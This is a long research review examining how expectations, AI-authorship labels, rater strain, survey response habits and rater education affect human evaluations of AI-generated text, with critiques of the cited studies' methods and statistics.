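Everyone then spent at least five minutes with the model on each of three tasks: trying to recreate a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and making up funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Afterwards, the oversold users lowered their ratings and the undersold users raised theirs, with larger changes when the description had been less accurate. This narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

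The groups did not have equally good models, because nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest. Of the 54 oversold users, 36 had the weakest model and 18 the middle one, while 36 of the 54 undersold users had the strongest. The remaining gap is more impressive because the oversold users gave higher ratings despite generally having worse models.

On the letters task, oversold users sent more and shorter messages, waited less between them and tended to give orders. Undersold users wrote longer messages and worked with the model more collaboratively. The phrases that oversold users submitted were also closer to the model's own wording, with a similarity of 0.32 against 0.17 for undersold users, where 1 means identical. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the descriptions of the model that users had read, but people with a weak model may have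 to ask again more often whatever they have read about it. The differences were small or inconsistent on the other two tasks. Because the letters task always came last, it is unclear whether the differences depend on the type of task or on time spent with the model.

The quality of the finished work depended on the model actually used. GPT-5 graded the submissions, and each step up in model strength raised the grade by about 0.44 standard deviations. A more flattering description of the model raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The description may still have had a modest effect, especially since the grades were noisy. They correlated at only 0.30 with human graders' scores, although the human graders agreed no better with one another.

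People's work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor, at 0.47 and 0.50. That is not very surprising, because saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it went up. Increased confidence in their own ability to do the tasks with the model, a more independent measure, had coefficients of 0.47 and 0.36.

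Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. This goes further than their evidence. Their participants read a sales page and then rated a model as a whole, whereas voters on the best-known leaderboards compare two answers before seeing which models wrote them. The conclusion applies better to satisfaction surveys and in-product ratings, where users know what they are using and have usually read the advertising.

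### Texts labelled as AI-made

Sometimes raters know nothing about the model except that an AI wrote the text. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, first tested whether this knowledge changes ratings of stories. They had ChatGPT write factual and fictional stories, and told some of their 1,383 participants that the writer was ChatGPT and the others that it was "an author". The two groups gave similar scores for quality, creativity and enjoyment.

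The second experiment used poems and had 1,342 participants. This time the AI label lowered all three scores by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, and the drop was mostly in poems written in the first person. In the story experiment, graduates reacted to the label more favourably than other participants did, but this was not the case in the poem experiment.

The same researchers then ran a series of 16 experiments on creative writing, starting with the one on poems. The series had 27,491 participants in total, according to Dolan (2026), *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. On average, the AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. For a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7, that is about 0.3 points. This average excludes the first experiment on stories because half of its stories were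 non-fiction, but including it makes little difference.

The researchers tried to remove the penalty for the AI label by giving the AI a name and a gender, having participants read articles about what AI can do, and describing the writing as a collaboration between a person and an AI. None of this reliably helped. Participants penalised the label even when asked to judge coherence and logic rather than artistry, and even when it was attached to prize-winning stories written by people. The best explanation the researchers found was that readers regard AI writing as less authentic.

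The label had a larger effect when people compared two texts directly. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, paired human texts with texts by three language models and collected 16,200 judgements from Mechanical Turk workers. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table gives the percentage who preferred the text a person had actually written.

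| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased paragraphs | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Correct labels raised the human texts' share by 15 or 16 percentage points. The abstract's figure of "over 30%" is a relative increase. Swapped labels lowered the share by 17 to 22 points, so the label mattered far more than the real author did. A direct comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the two labels appear side by side and may be the most obvious difference between the texts. The comparison without labels was not entirely neutral, because the researchers first asked those workers to guess which text a person had written.

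*Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster et al., 2026) found a similar penalty among people with some knowledge of the subject. At the University of Bonn, 145 medical students took a 40-question practice exam in neurophysiology. A lecturer had written half of the questions and ChatGPT the other half. The researchers divided the questions into two blocks, each with ten questions from each source, and labelled one block as the lecturer's work and the other as ChatGPT's. After each question, students rated its wording and its relevance to their real exam.

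The ChatGPT label reduced the odds of a higher rating for wording by 43%, and the reduction was about the same for both kinds of question. Who actually wrote the questions made no significant difference to this rating. The label lowered ratings of relevance only slightly, and students rated ChatGPT's questions as more relevant than the lecturer's under either label. Students who said they knew a lot about AI, or had a more positive attitude to it, were no less affected by the label when they rated relevance.

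The paper describes the lecturer's block as the first and ChatGPT's as the second, and mentions random order only within each block. This is a weakness of the experiment, because students who got tired, or who gave lower scores as they went on, would produce the same pattern as students who disliked AI. But a general decline should have lowered both ratings, and relevance hardly fell, so order probably isn't the whole explanation.

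The effect of an AI label also depends on what people are judging. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that political messages changed people's views about as much with the label as without it. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of science and health posts. The label lowered the ratings of true posts but often raised those of false ones. In a study of AI output, such an effect would reduce the difference between the scores of good and bad outputs.

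In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), telling readers that a writer had used AI lowered the average quality rating of essays and stories, and often increased the variation between ratings. The variation probably increased because some readers object to AI writing much more than others do.

The penalty that raters give a text when they know an AI wrote it is a bias in a study of correctness or writing skill. It distorts results most when researchers compare AI with people, because it lowers only the AI's scores. In a study of enjoyment, the lower scores may be accurate, since readers may really enjoy a story less when they know an AI wrote it.

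### Strain that many raters share

All these effects come from something the rater reads. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could also shift the judgements of many raters together. The people who rank outputs for AI training often work for contractors, and some may also have to label violent or abusive material. If prolonged stress changes these workers' preferences, the training data will reflect the change. Strained raters might, for example, prefer a reply that offers immediate and intense emotional support to a more measured one.

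The usual model of pairwise comparison gives each reply a score, and the probability that a rater picks reply y over reply y′ depends on the difference between the two scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the scores depend on s, which here stands for the rater's state and not for severity:

P(y beats y′ | s) = σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s))

Here r is the score, and σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. A dataset records the average of these probabilities over all the states that raters were in. Suppose that rested raters choose the intensely supportive reply 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If raters are under strain for 40% of the judgements, they choose that reply in 56% of all judgements. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions will not return this figure to 50%, because strain has added to the shared bias.

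Shared conditions could also make raters' errors similar, which would make a large panel's average less precise than the panel's size suggests. If the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of 0.05 with one another, their average is about as precise as the average of 17 independent raters.

The proposal offers an audit method but no data on raters. It sets out a hypothesis, five predictions, and a plan for a pilot study that would look for signs of the bias in the replies of publicly available models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that much less evidence covers people who rank replies. Public datasets rarely record raters' workload, breaks or earlier tasks, and testing some of the predictions requires data that only companies have.

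Even a successful audit of models' replies would leave the cause uncertain. A model may be too quick to validate its users because its raters were under strain, or because people who feel well also like validation. Researchers could test this more convincingly with an experiment in which the same raters judge similar pairs of replies before and after a distressing task, while a control group does a neutral task instead.

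### What blinding, random order and separate questions can fix

Blinding means hiding who or what produced an output. The table compares it with the two other common remedies. Where no experiment has tested a remedy, the entry is inferred from how the remedy works.

| Influence | Blinding | Random order | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reply with a score | No | No | Reduced the effect by almost half in one experiment |
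| Wording of the question | No | No | No |
| Position of two outputs | No | Yes, on average | No |
| Direction of the scale | No | Yes, on average, if half the raters get each direction | No |
| Effect of earlier questions or outputs | No | Yes, on average | Partly |
| Halo effect between qualities | No | No | Partly |
| Expectations about the model | Yes, unless raters recognise it | No | No |
| AI label | Yes, unless raters guess | No | No |
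| Shared strain | No | No, except for changes during a session | No |

A rater who habitually picks, say, the second output will still do so when the order is randomized, but the habit then adds random error instead of bias, and a larger panel reduces that error.

Someone who has just scored a text for readability still remembers that score when the coherence question appears on the next screen, so one answer can affect the other even when the questions are separate. Researchers who can afford a larger panel can prevent this by asking each person about only one quality. A rater's general impression of the text can still influence that single score.

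Researchers can address the effects of wording and anchors by using the same form for every system and not treating the average score as meaningful in itself. If they need the absolute level, they can give random halves of the panel different versions of the form. If the two averages differ by half a point, the score is uncertain by at least that much, however narrow its confidence interval.

Blinding works only if raters can't identify the source. In Zhu and colleagues' study, workers who saw no labels guessed the human author correctly about half the time for rephrased paragraphs and persuasive writing, but 57% of the time for summaries. Regular users of a chatbot may do better because they know its style. Researchers can check by asking raters to guess the source after the last rating, so that the question doesn't influence the scores.

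## Do less educated people answer surveys differently?

Changing the form does not remove every bias, so researchers also try to choose raters who are less prone to bias. The case for choosing them by education comes mostly from ordinary surveys about politics, health or personality, in which people with less schooling often seem to take more shortcuts. Most of the differences are modest, and some of the clearest are between people who left school early and everyone else. A degree requirement also excludes people who finished school but have no degree.

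### Four steps, and how people skip them

To answer a survey question carefully, a respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines the results into a judgement, and matches that judgement to one of the answers offered. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) described these four steps for questions about attitudes in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. Krosnick (1999) used the same steps to explain satisficing in *Survey Research*.

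In weak satisficing, people take all four steps but carelessly, for example by stopping at the first answer that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, they skip memory and judgement and pick something easy to defend, such as the midpoint of the scale, "don't know", or agreement with whatever the question asserts.

Krosnick argues that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. Ability includes skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic, and having an opinion ready. Motivation depends on whether people enjoy thinking, care about the topic, believe the survey is useful, and still have energy.

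Education is therefore a proxy for part of one of these causes. A bored graduate can satisfice, and someone who left school at 16 may have thought about the topic for years.

### Agreeing with both sides

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers can detect it by asking people about both a statement and its opposite. Across ten studies that Krosnick reviews, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven other studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its opposite, while 10% disagreed with both. He estimates that the average effect is about 10%.

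Satisficing is one explanation for acquiescence. People tend to look for reasons to agree first, and some get tired before they look for reasons to disagree. Others may agree out of politeness, or defer to a researcher they see as having higher status. Studies are about evenly split on whether people of lower social status acquiesce more, as deference would predict. Limited cognitive skills, hard questions and fatigue predict acquiescence more reliably, which fits satisficing better.

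Narayan and Krosnick (1996), in *Education Moderates Some Response Effects in Attitude Measurement*, were among the researchers who found more acquiescence in less educated people. Meisenberg and Williams (2008), in *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?*, used the World Values Survey to study both acquiescence and extreme responding, the habit of choosing the end points of a scale. In most world regions, both habits were more common among people with less education, and also among older and poorer people.

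Acquiescence also varies by country. Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak (2017), in *Acquiescence response styles*, analysed almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries and attributed 15% of the variance in acquiescence to differences between countries in corruption and collectivism. Education and conservatism explained part of the variation within countries. Raters recruited from several countries could therefore still differ greatly in acquiescence even if they were all graduates.

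Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of what they say, can damage data from personality questionnaires. Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five, which they identify by checking which questionnaire items correlate. *The measurement equivalence of Big-Five factor markers* (2010) compared education levels in two large samples representative of German adults. The five traits emerged with "textbook-like clarity" among highly educated people, but the pattern was blurry at lower levels of education. Acquiescence could produce this result. Someone who agrees both that they are outgoing and that they are reserved makes two opposite items look compatible, and enough people answering this way will obscure the pattern. Less educated people might also have understood some items differently.

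### How large are the differences?

A statistically significant effect in a sample of 40,000 can be tiny. In *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023) report effects by educational qualification in two British surveys. One was an online panel of about 25,000 people, who filled in the questionnaire themselves, as raters of AI output usually do. The researchers measured straightlining (giving the same or nearly the same answer to a run of questions), saying "don't know", and choosing the midpoint. For each habit, they identified the tenth of respondents who did it most.

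The table converts their coefficients into odds of being in that tenth, relative to people with a postgraduate degree. The odds are adjusted for age, sex, attention to politics and two personality traits. A-levels are school exams usually taken at 18, and GCSEs at 16.

| Highest qualification | Straightlining | "Don't know" | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate degree | 1.17 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
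| A-levels | 1.39 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| GCSEs | 2.07 | 1.74 | 1.23 |
| Below GCSEs | 2.65 | 1.97 | 1.16 |
| None | 2.70 | 1.83 | 0.99 |

Straightlining was more common among less educated people, but the steep increase was below the cutoff a degree requirement would set. The odds of straightlining were only about 18% higher for people with A-levels than for people with an undergraduate degree, but 50% higher for people with GCSEs than for people with A-levels. None of the differences in choosing the midpoint was statistically significant.

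Even the largest difference leaves a lot of overlap between education groups. If 6% of postgraduates were heavy straightliners, odds 2.7 times as high would mean that 15% of otherwise similar people with no qualifications were too. Excluding everyone with no qualifications would also remove the 85% who weren't heavy straightliners.

The second survey, of 36,817 people mostly interviewed at home, showed a less regular pattern. Compared with graduates, people with GCSEs had 38% higher odds of heavy straightlining, but people with no qualifications had only 11% higher odds, which was not statistically significant. However, people with no qualifications had twice the odds of graduates of frequently answering "don't know". Sturgis and Brunton-Smith doubt that these answers are a good sign of satisficing, since many people who say they don't know are telling the truth.

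This survey also included tests of memory, verbal fluency and arithmetic. People who scored higher on them were less likely to show any of the three habits, even among people with the same qualifications. The researchers conclude that education is a "rather inexact proxy" for ability. But the tests take effort, so careless people may have scored below their real ability, which would exaggerate the link between ability and the habits.

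Motivation mattered as well. People low in conscientiousness had about a 12% chance of being among the heaviest users of the midpoint, compared with 6% for people high in it. Requiring a degree would select for conscientiousness only to the extent that conscientious people are more likely to get degrees.

Another measure of satisficing is how much the order of the answers affects which one people choose. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) combined 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls, with an average of 853 people in each. Interviewers read two options in one order to half the respondents and in the reverse order to the rest. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it was read last. The effect was larger for questions that were hard to understand, especially among the least educated.

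"Least educated" here means people who had not finished high school. Holbrook and colleagues put them in a separate group because Narayan and Krosnick had found stronger order effects in the low-education group than in the middle and high groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Holbrook and colleagues counted anyone with some college education as highly educated, with or without a degree. Such evidence might justify excluding people who did not finish high school, but it doesn't support requiring a bachelor's degree rather than two years of college.

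### The same people in ten surveys

If education produces a general style of answering, that style should appear whatever the survey is about. Bais, Schouten and Toepoel tested this with a Dutch panel in *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* (2022), a Statistics Canada journal article. About 6,700 people answered up to ten surveys on topics such as health, income, religion and politics, with 2,074 usable questions in total. The researchers counted eight behaviours, including acquiescence, extreme answers and straightlining, and compared each education group with everyone else.

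They measured the gaps with an adapted form of Cliff's delta. In its usual form, this is the probability that a random member of one group shows more of a behaviour than a random member of the other, minus the reverse probability. Zero means no difference, and the researchers counted values from 0.11 to 0.28 as small. These were the results over all the surveys together:

| Behaviour | Primary school only | University |
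|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | −0.13 | +0.22 |
| Extreme answers | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Straightlining | −0.14 | +0.12 |
| "Don't know" | +0.20 | −0.21 |
| Neutral midpoint | +0.14 | −0.18 |

University graduates were more likely than other people to agree with statements and to straightline (give the same answer to a series of questions). The usual argument for restricting raters by education assumes the opposite. Education made no difference to how often people gave extreme answers. Graduates gave fewer "don't know" and midpoint answers, the only results that fit that argument.

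No education group showed any of the eight behaviours either more or less than other people in all or almost all of the surveys. Some groups showed more of a behaviour in one survey and less in another. Bais and colleagues conclude that the survey and its questions may matter more than the respondent's cognitive ability, and they advise against adapting surveys to respondents' education as a general rule.

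The acquiescence result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bais and colleagues counted every answer of 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point agreement scale as acquiescent, along with answers such as "satisfied" and "yes". A graduate who sincerely reports being satisfied with life therefore counts as acquiescent. The questions included positively and negatively worded items, but not the matched pairs of opposites that distinguish a habit of agreeing from real agreement. Straightlining has the same problem, because identical answers can be sincere. The researchers acknowledge this and call the behaviours only potentially undesirable.

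The study therefore doesn't overturn the evidence that less educated people acquiesce more. But it does show that a researcher can't predict from education alone the pattern of someone's answers in a new questionnaire, or even the direction in which they will differ from other people's. Individuals may be more consistent than groups in some ways. *Investigating Response Patterns across Surveys* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found signs that people were consistently fast or slow from one survey to the next.

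### Which of these habits can affect ratings of AI output?

Acquiescence can affect ratings when a form asks raters whether they agree with a statement, such as "this answer is accurate". It doesn't arise when they choose between answer A and answer B or score a text from "very bad" to "very good", because there is no statement to agree with. When all the statements are favourable, an acquiescent rater acts much like a lenient one, which does little harm to a comparison if every rater scores all the systems.

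Yes/no checklists carry more risk, because people also say yes too often to yes/no questions. Suppose 4% of texts contain a certain error, and raters catch every case but also say yes to 3% of the clean texts. More than 40% of their yes answers would be wrong. With Hosking and colleagues' checklist, however, the larger problem was missed errors, which look more like a sign of low effort than of a habit of saying yes.

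Extreme responding also depends on the scale, because it exaggerates the distances between scores. Raters choosing between two outputs can't do this unless the form asks how much better one of them is. On a rating scale, straightlining means giving every text the same score, such as a 4. Krosnick reports that rankings are generally more reliable and valid than separate ratings, and that the difference in validity disappeared once researchers removed people who gave everything the same score. A pairwise comparison is a ranking of two items, so it should bring some of this benefit. Raters can still choose without reading the texts, however, and if the form allows ties, they can straightline by calling every pair equal.

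Low effort can affect both kinds of rating, and some forms of it do more damage than others. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one. If 40% of the panel clicks at random, the correct answer still wins with 56% of the votes. But if those 40% skim both texts and judge mostly by length, so that only 30% of them choose the short answer, its share falls to 48% and it loses. Strong satisficing, such as random clicking, mainly adds noise, while weak satisficing, such as skimming, can add to the shared bias because people who skim tend to notice the same things.

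The theory predicts that people rating AI output will often skim, because they have to read two long texts and perhaps check their facts, which is harder than recalling an opinion for a typical survey question. If the effect of education grows with difficulty, as it did in the telephone polls, it could be larger for these ratings than for an ordinary survey. But general education may matter less than knowledge of the subject, since raters who know the subject will find the same comparison easier.

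Panel members also differ from the general population. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* notes that outside rich, highly educated countries, personality questionnaires work less well in face-to-face interviews than online, possibly because people who answer online are better at this kind of task. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith expect online panels to underrepresent people with little motivation to complete surveys. Rating platforms also filter people by measures such as approval rate. If a filter removed two-thirds of the heavy straightliners from two education groups where they made up 15% and 6%, they would make up about 6% and 2% of the people who remained, so the difference between the groups would be much smaller.

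Experience could also lower the quality of answers. Someone who has completed a thousand paid tasks has practiced reading instructions, but has also had time to learn how little effort a task requires, and people at any level of education can learn that.

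## Does education predict how people rate AI output?

Survey research gives reasons to expect small differences between graduates and other raters. Testing this requires raters with different levels of education to judge the same outputs under the same conditions. Wu and Aji's study cannot isolate the effect of education, because its two groups also differed in pay and time spent. Few other studies were designed to test education, and most collected it as one of several background variables.

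Education could affect how severely people rate, which outputs they prefer, or both. A difference in severity doesn't change the ranking if the same people rate all the systems, but a difference in preference can change which system ranks first. Comparing average scores between education groups reveals only a difference in severity. To find a difference in preference, researchers have to check whether the gap between two outputs' scores varies with the raters' education.

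### Reading passages and judging emails

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected the POPQUORN dataset from 1,484 people on Prolific. The panel matched the US population on sex, age and race, but not on education. In one task, 459 people each read ten Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answer to a question about each. In two others, 506 people rated the politeness of workplace emails and 262 rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, both on a 5-point scale.

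The table shows how raters with degrees differed from raters with a high school education, after adjusting for gender, race and age. Reading scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the highlighted words match a reference answer. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Task | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | +0.027 | +0.060* |
| Politeness rating | −0.145* | −0.135* |
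| Offensiveness rating | −0.015 | +0.052 |

People with graduate degrees matched the reference answers better. The gain for a college degree, the usual cutoff for an education restriction, was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Both gains were smaller than some differences between age groups. For example, people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.116 higher than the youngest raters. The reading score is an imperfect measure of understanding, since many people found the right answer but highlighted too many words around it.

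The reading result is relevant because finding a fact in an encyclopedia passage takes some of the same skill as checking an AI summary against its source. But none of these texts came from a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that people with degrees give better ratings of AI output.

The politeness result is a difference in severity. On average, raters gave 2.8 to the original emails and 3.6 to versions that other participants had rewritten to be more polite. If raters with a college degree score both versions 0.14 points lower, the gap is still 0.8. Pei and Jurgens estimated only the average difference between education groups, so their analysis doesn't show whether the gap varied with education.

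The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because the regression allows for differences between emails but not for lasting differences between raters. Each person rated 50 emails, so the regression treats 50 scores from one harsh rater as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a fifth of the variation that the emails don't explain came from lasting differences between raters, the correct standard errors would be about three times as large for politeness and about 1.7 times as large for reading, where each person gave ten answers. The politeness gap for a college degree would still be almost three standard errors from zero, but the reading gain for a graduate degree would be only two, which is borderline.

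*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) gives similar evidence on judging truth, this time using tweets written by both AI and humans. Education accounted for 2% to 6% of the variation in how well people told true tweets from false ones, depending on the statistical method. It was not significantly related to how well they told AI tweets from human ones.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) has the largest sample for ratings of chatbot replies. In the study, 252 paid raters in the United States and India judged the safety of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. Fifty raters had a high school education or less, and 196 had been to college. Homan and colleagues highlight an effect of education only among the ten Indigenous raters. Splitting ten people by education leaves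 very small groups, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Chatbots compared with therapists

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) tests preference more directly. The researchers took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply, and paired each therapist's answer with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. On Prolific, 150 American users each rated the answers to three questions without knowing that some came from AI. For each answer, they said how far they agreed with five statements, such as "This response is clear."

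The users gave the chatbots higher ratings on all five statements. Wang and colleagues then modelled each user's rating of the chatbot's answer minus their rating of the therapist's answer. Subtracting removes the effects of the user's severity and any general habit of agreeing with statements. Education did not significantly predict this difference.

This null result is compatible with a fairly large effect. About 89 of the users had at least a four-year degree and 61 did not. With those group sizes, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations. The actual analysis had less power because it also adjusted for age, race, gender and home state. Only about 16 users had stopped at high school, and a simple comparison of them with everyone else would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations.

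The published results table omits education, so readers can't tell whether the estimated effect was close to zero or large but uncertain. A confidence interval would show which effect sizes the data can exclude. A study would need about 390 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) reports another null result. The number of years raters had spent in a PhD programme did not significantly predict their scores. But almost all the raters were doctoral students, so the study can't show what difference a first degree makes.

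### Choosing an answer known to be false

One might expect graduates to care more about truth. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) tested how much people value truth when they don't have to detect errors themselves. Its four experiments involved 300 US Mechanical Turk workers, all with approval rates above 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Each worker made five choices between two versions of a ChatGPT answer.

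In the first experiment, workers chose between two versions of the same answer. One had true statements in bold and underlined, and false ones in grey and crossed out. The other had no marks. Workers chose the unmarked version 60% of the time. In the second experiment, after choosing, workers also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen version was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They chose the unmarked version 51% of the time.

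The other two experiments covered events too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data. The instructions explained that one answer stated this limitation and the other gave false information. Workers chose the false answer 70% of the time when they only had to choose, and 68% when they also had to judge a sentence.

These choices are hard to reconcile with what the workers said they wanted. In the fourth experiment, they rated how important it was that ChatGPT give only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then eat junk food. Workers also said that the unmarked answers looked neater, which may explain the first experiment better than indifference to truth does. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain why workers chose false answers, since 85% of their judgements were correct after they had chosen one.

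Education had no significant relationship with the choices in the first three experiments. In the fourth it had a strong one:

| Highest education | Number of choices | Chose the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 10 | 10% |
| Bachelor's degree | 350 | 76% |
| Graduate degree | 44 | 16% |

People with bachelor's degrees chose falsehoods far more often than people with either less or more education. This pattern is odd, and the groups are tiny. Each person made five choices, so the group with ten choices had two people and the group with 44 had about nine. The test also treated every choice as independent, although one person's five choices are likely to be similar. Dividing the test statistic by five, the harshest correction for this, reduces it from 81 to about 16, which would usually still be significant, but the test is unreliable with so few people. The table's choices also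 add up to 404, although the experiment had 400.

In the table, requiring a bachelor's degree, the usual cutoff, would have removed about two people and raised the share choosing falsehoods from 68% to 70%. Nearly everyone in this experiment already reported a degree. When that is true, a degree requirement changes little, and a comparison by education has little statistical power.

### A German survey in which education did matter

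*User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of education on preference. The researchers recruited 224 people in Germany through websites, social media and flyers, and 48% of the participants had a university degree. Participants read a question from a health forum and two answers to it, one by a physiotherapist and one by ChatGPT-4, and rated both answers for empathy and comprehensibility.

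Most people favoured the AI answer, 86% on empathy and 87% on comprehensibility. The researchers then tested whether education, age, sex, native language or a health background predicted this preference. They ranked education in five levels, from a lower secondary certificate to a university degree. Each step up multiplied the odds of favouring the AI answer on empathy by 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.70). If 80% of people at one level favoured it, about 88% at the next level up would.

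Education did not significantly predict comprehensibility ratings. The paper gives no estimate for this effect, so it could be similar in size to the effect on empathy ratings, with only the empathy effect passing the threshold for significance. The results therefore don't show that education affects judgements of empathy but not of clarity.

The empathy estimate is fragile because the model estimated the effects of five characteristics when only 32 people did not favour the AI answer. The answers also differed in more than authorship. The AI answer had about 290 words, with numbered sections and bullet points, while the physiotherapist wrote about 55 words of general advice. Everyone read the physiotherapist's answer first.

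In this study, the more educated participants were more likely to favour the long, formatted answer, whereas researchers who restrict their panels often hope that graduates will be less swayed by length and formatting. The participants who favoured that answer may have been right, since three other physiotherapists also rated it as more accurate and more complete. Because the study used only one pair of answers, it can't show whether education made people better judges or made them prefer more detail.

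### Scale AI's leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger collection of votes from people whose education is on record. Users of the company's chat application talk to AI models about whatever they like. The application occasionally shows them two answers to their latest message, without naming the models. They can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", or skip the comparison. Scale AI ranks the models on a leaderboard by these votes, after adjusting for length, formatting and loading time.

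Gu (2025) writes in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that people can compare models by categories that include users' education, and that the company can verify each user's level of education. According to the technical report, the company classifies users from their résumés. This provides more information than a tick box, but it isn't the same as confirming a degree with a university.

The categories also mix education with employment. "College" means current undergraduates. "Professional" means college graduates who work in a professional field, whether they have a bachelor's or a master's degree. "Graduate" means people who have completed or are enrolled in a doctoral or research programme. Scale AI counts all three groups when it reports that 88.6% of users have a college degree, but the 32.0% in the "College" group are still studying for one. Only 5.1% of users have a high school education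 or less.

Neither document ranks models by raters' education. Gu lists differences by region, language and age, but not by education. The report shows that a mostly college-educated group of users favoured longer answers. An answer won 67% of its comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival, and only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Some of the longer answers were no doubt better. The group included too few less educated users to show whether education weakens the preference for length.

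A ranking by education would still be hard to interpret, because users write their own prompts. Suppose graduates and other users judge answers in the same way, and model A beats its rival in 60% of comparisons on hard prompts and 45% on easy ones. If 60% of graduates' prompts are hard but only 20% of other users' prompts are, A wins 54% of graduates' votes and 48% of other users' votes. Graduates would appear to prefer A and other users its rival, even though the groups differ only in the prompts they write.

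The company's own data suggest this is a real problem. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that people ask harder questions in their own field. Among prompts about their own field, 61% of those from medical professionals and 51% of those from legal professionals were highly difficult. In the technical report, versions of Claude that reason at length before answering beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easy ones.

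Gu and colleagues also found that a user's profession helped predict which model they preferred, even after adjusting for the prompt's topic. But adjusting for broad topics doesn't make the prompts equivalent, since a doctor and a patient may ask very different questions about medicine. With more than 100,000 comparisons, even small differences can be statistically significant. A fairer test would show the same prompts and answers to both groups, or at least compare prompts of the same topic and difficulty.

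Scale AI has a commercial interest in these results, because it stands to gain if developers believe that raters' backgrounds matter. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes it as a data-labelling start-up whose voters are unpaid but get free access to leading models. On the page that announces the leaderboard, the company also offers to match customers with "the right experts". Its findings may still be right, but independent researchers can't easily check them because the company keeps the votes behind the rankings private.

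### How much of a rating do background traits explain?

Even when traits such as age and education predict ratings, they may explain very little of the variation between individual scores. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) estimated this for ten sets of ratings, mostly of social media posts. Background traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The text being rated explained far more, up to about 70%. By contrast, traits and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

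In POPQUORN, all the recorded rater traits together, including education, explained 2.9% of the variance in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings. Differences between the texts explained 29% and 44%, respectively. Most of the variation that the texts don't explain comes from something other than the recorded traits, such as the raters' personality, experience or inconsistency.

More detailed information about raters can explain more of the variation in their ratings. *iNews* (2025) collected a wide range of personal details from people who rated how strongly news posts affected them emotionally. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variance in one of these ratings, and adding the personal details raised this to 28.6%. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of education, and emotional reactions to news may be more personal than judgements of a chatbot's answer. *Unpacking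 Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, 2026) did use chatbot answers, and found that age divided people's preferences more than any other trait it analysed, but it did not analyse education.

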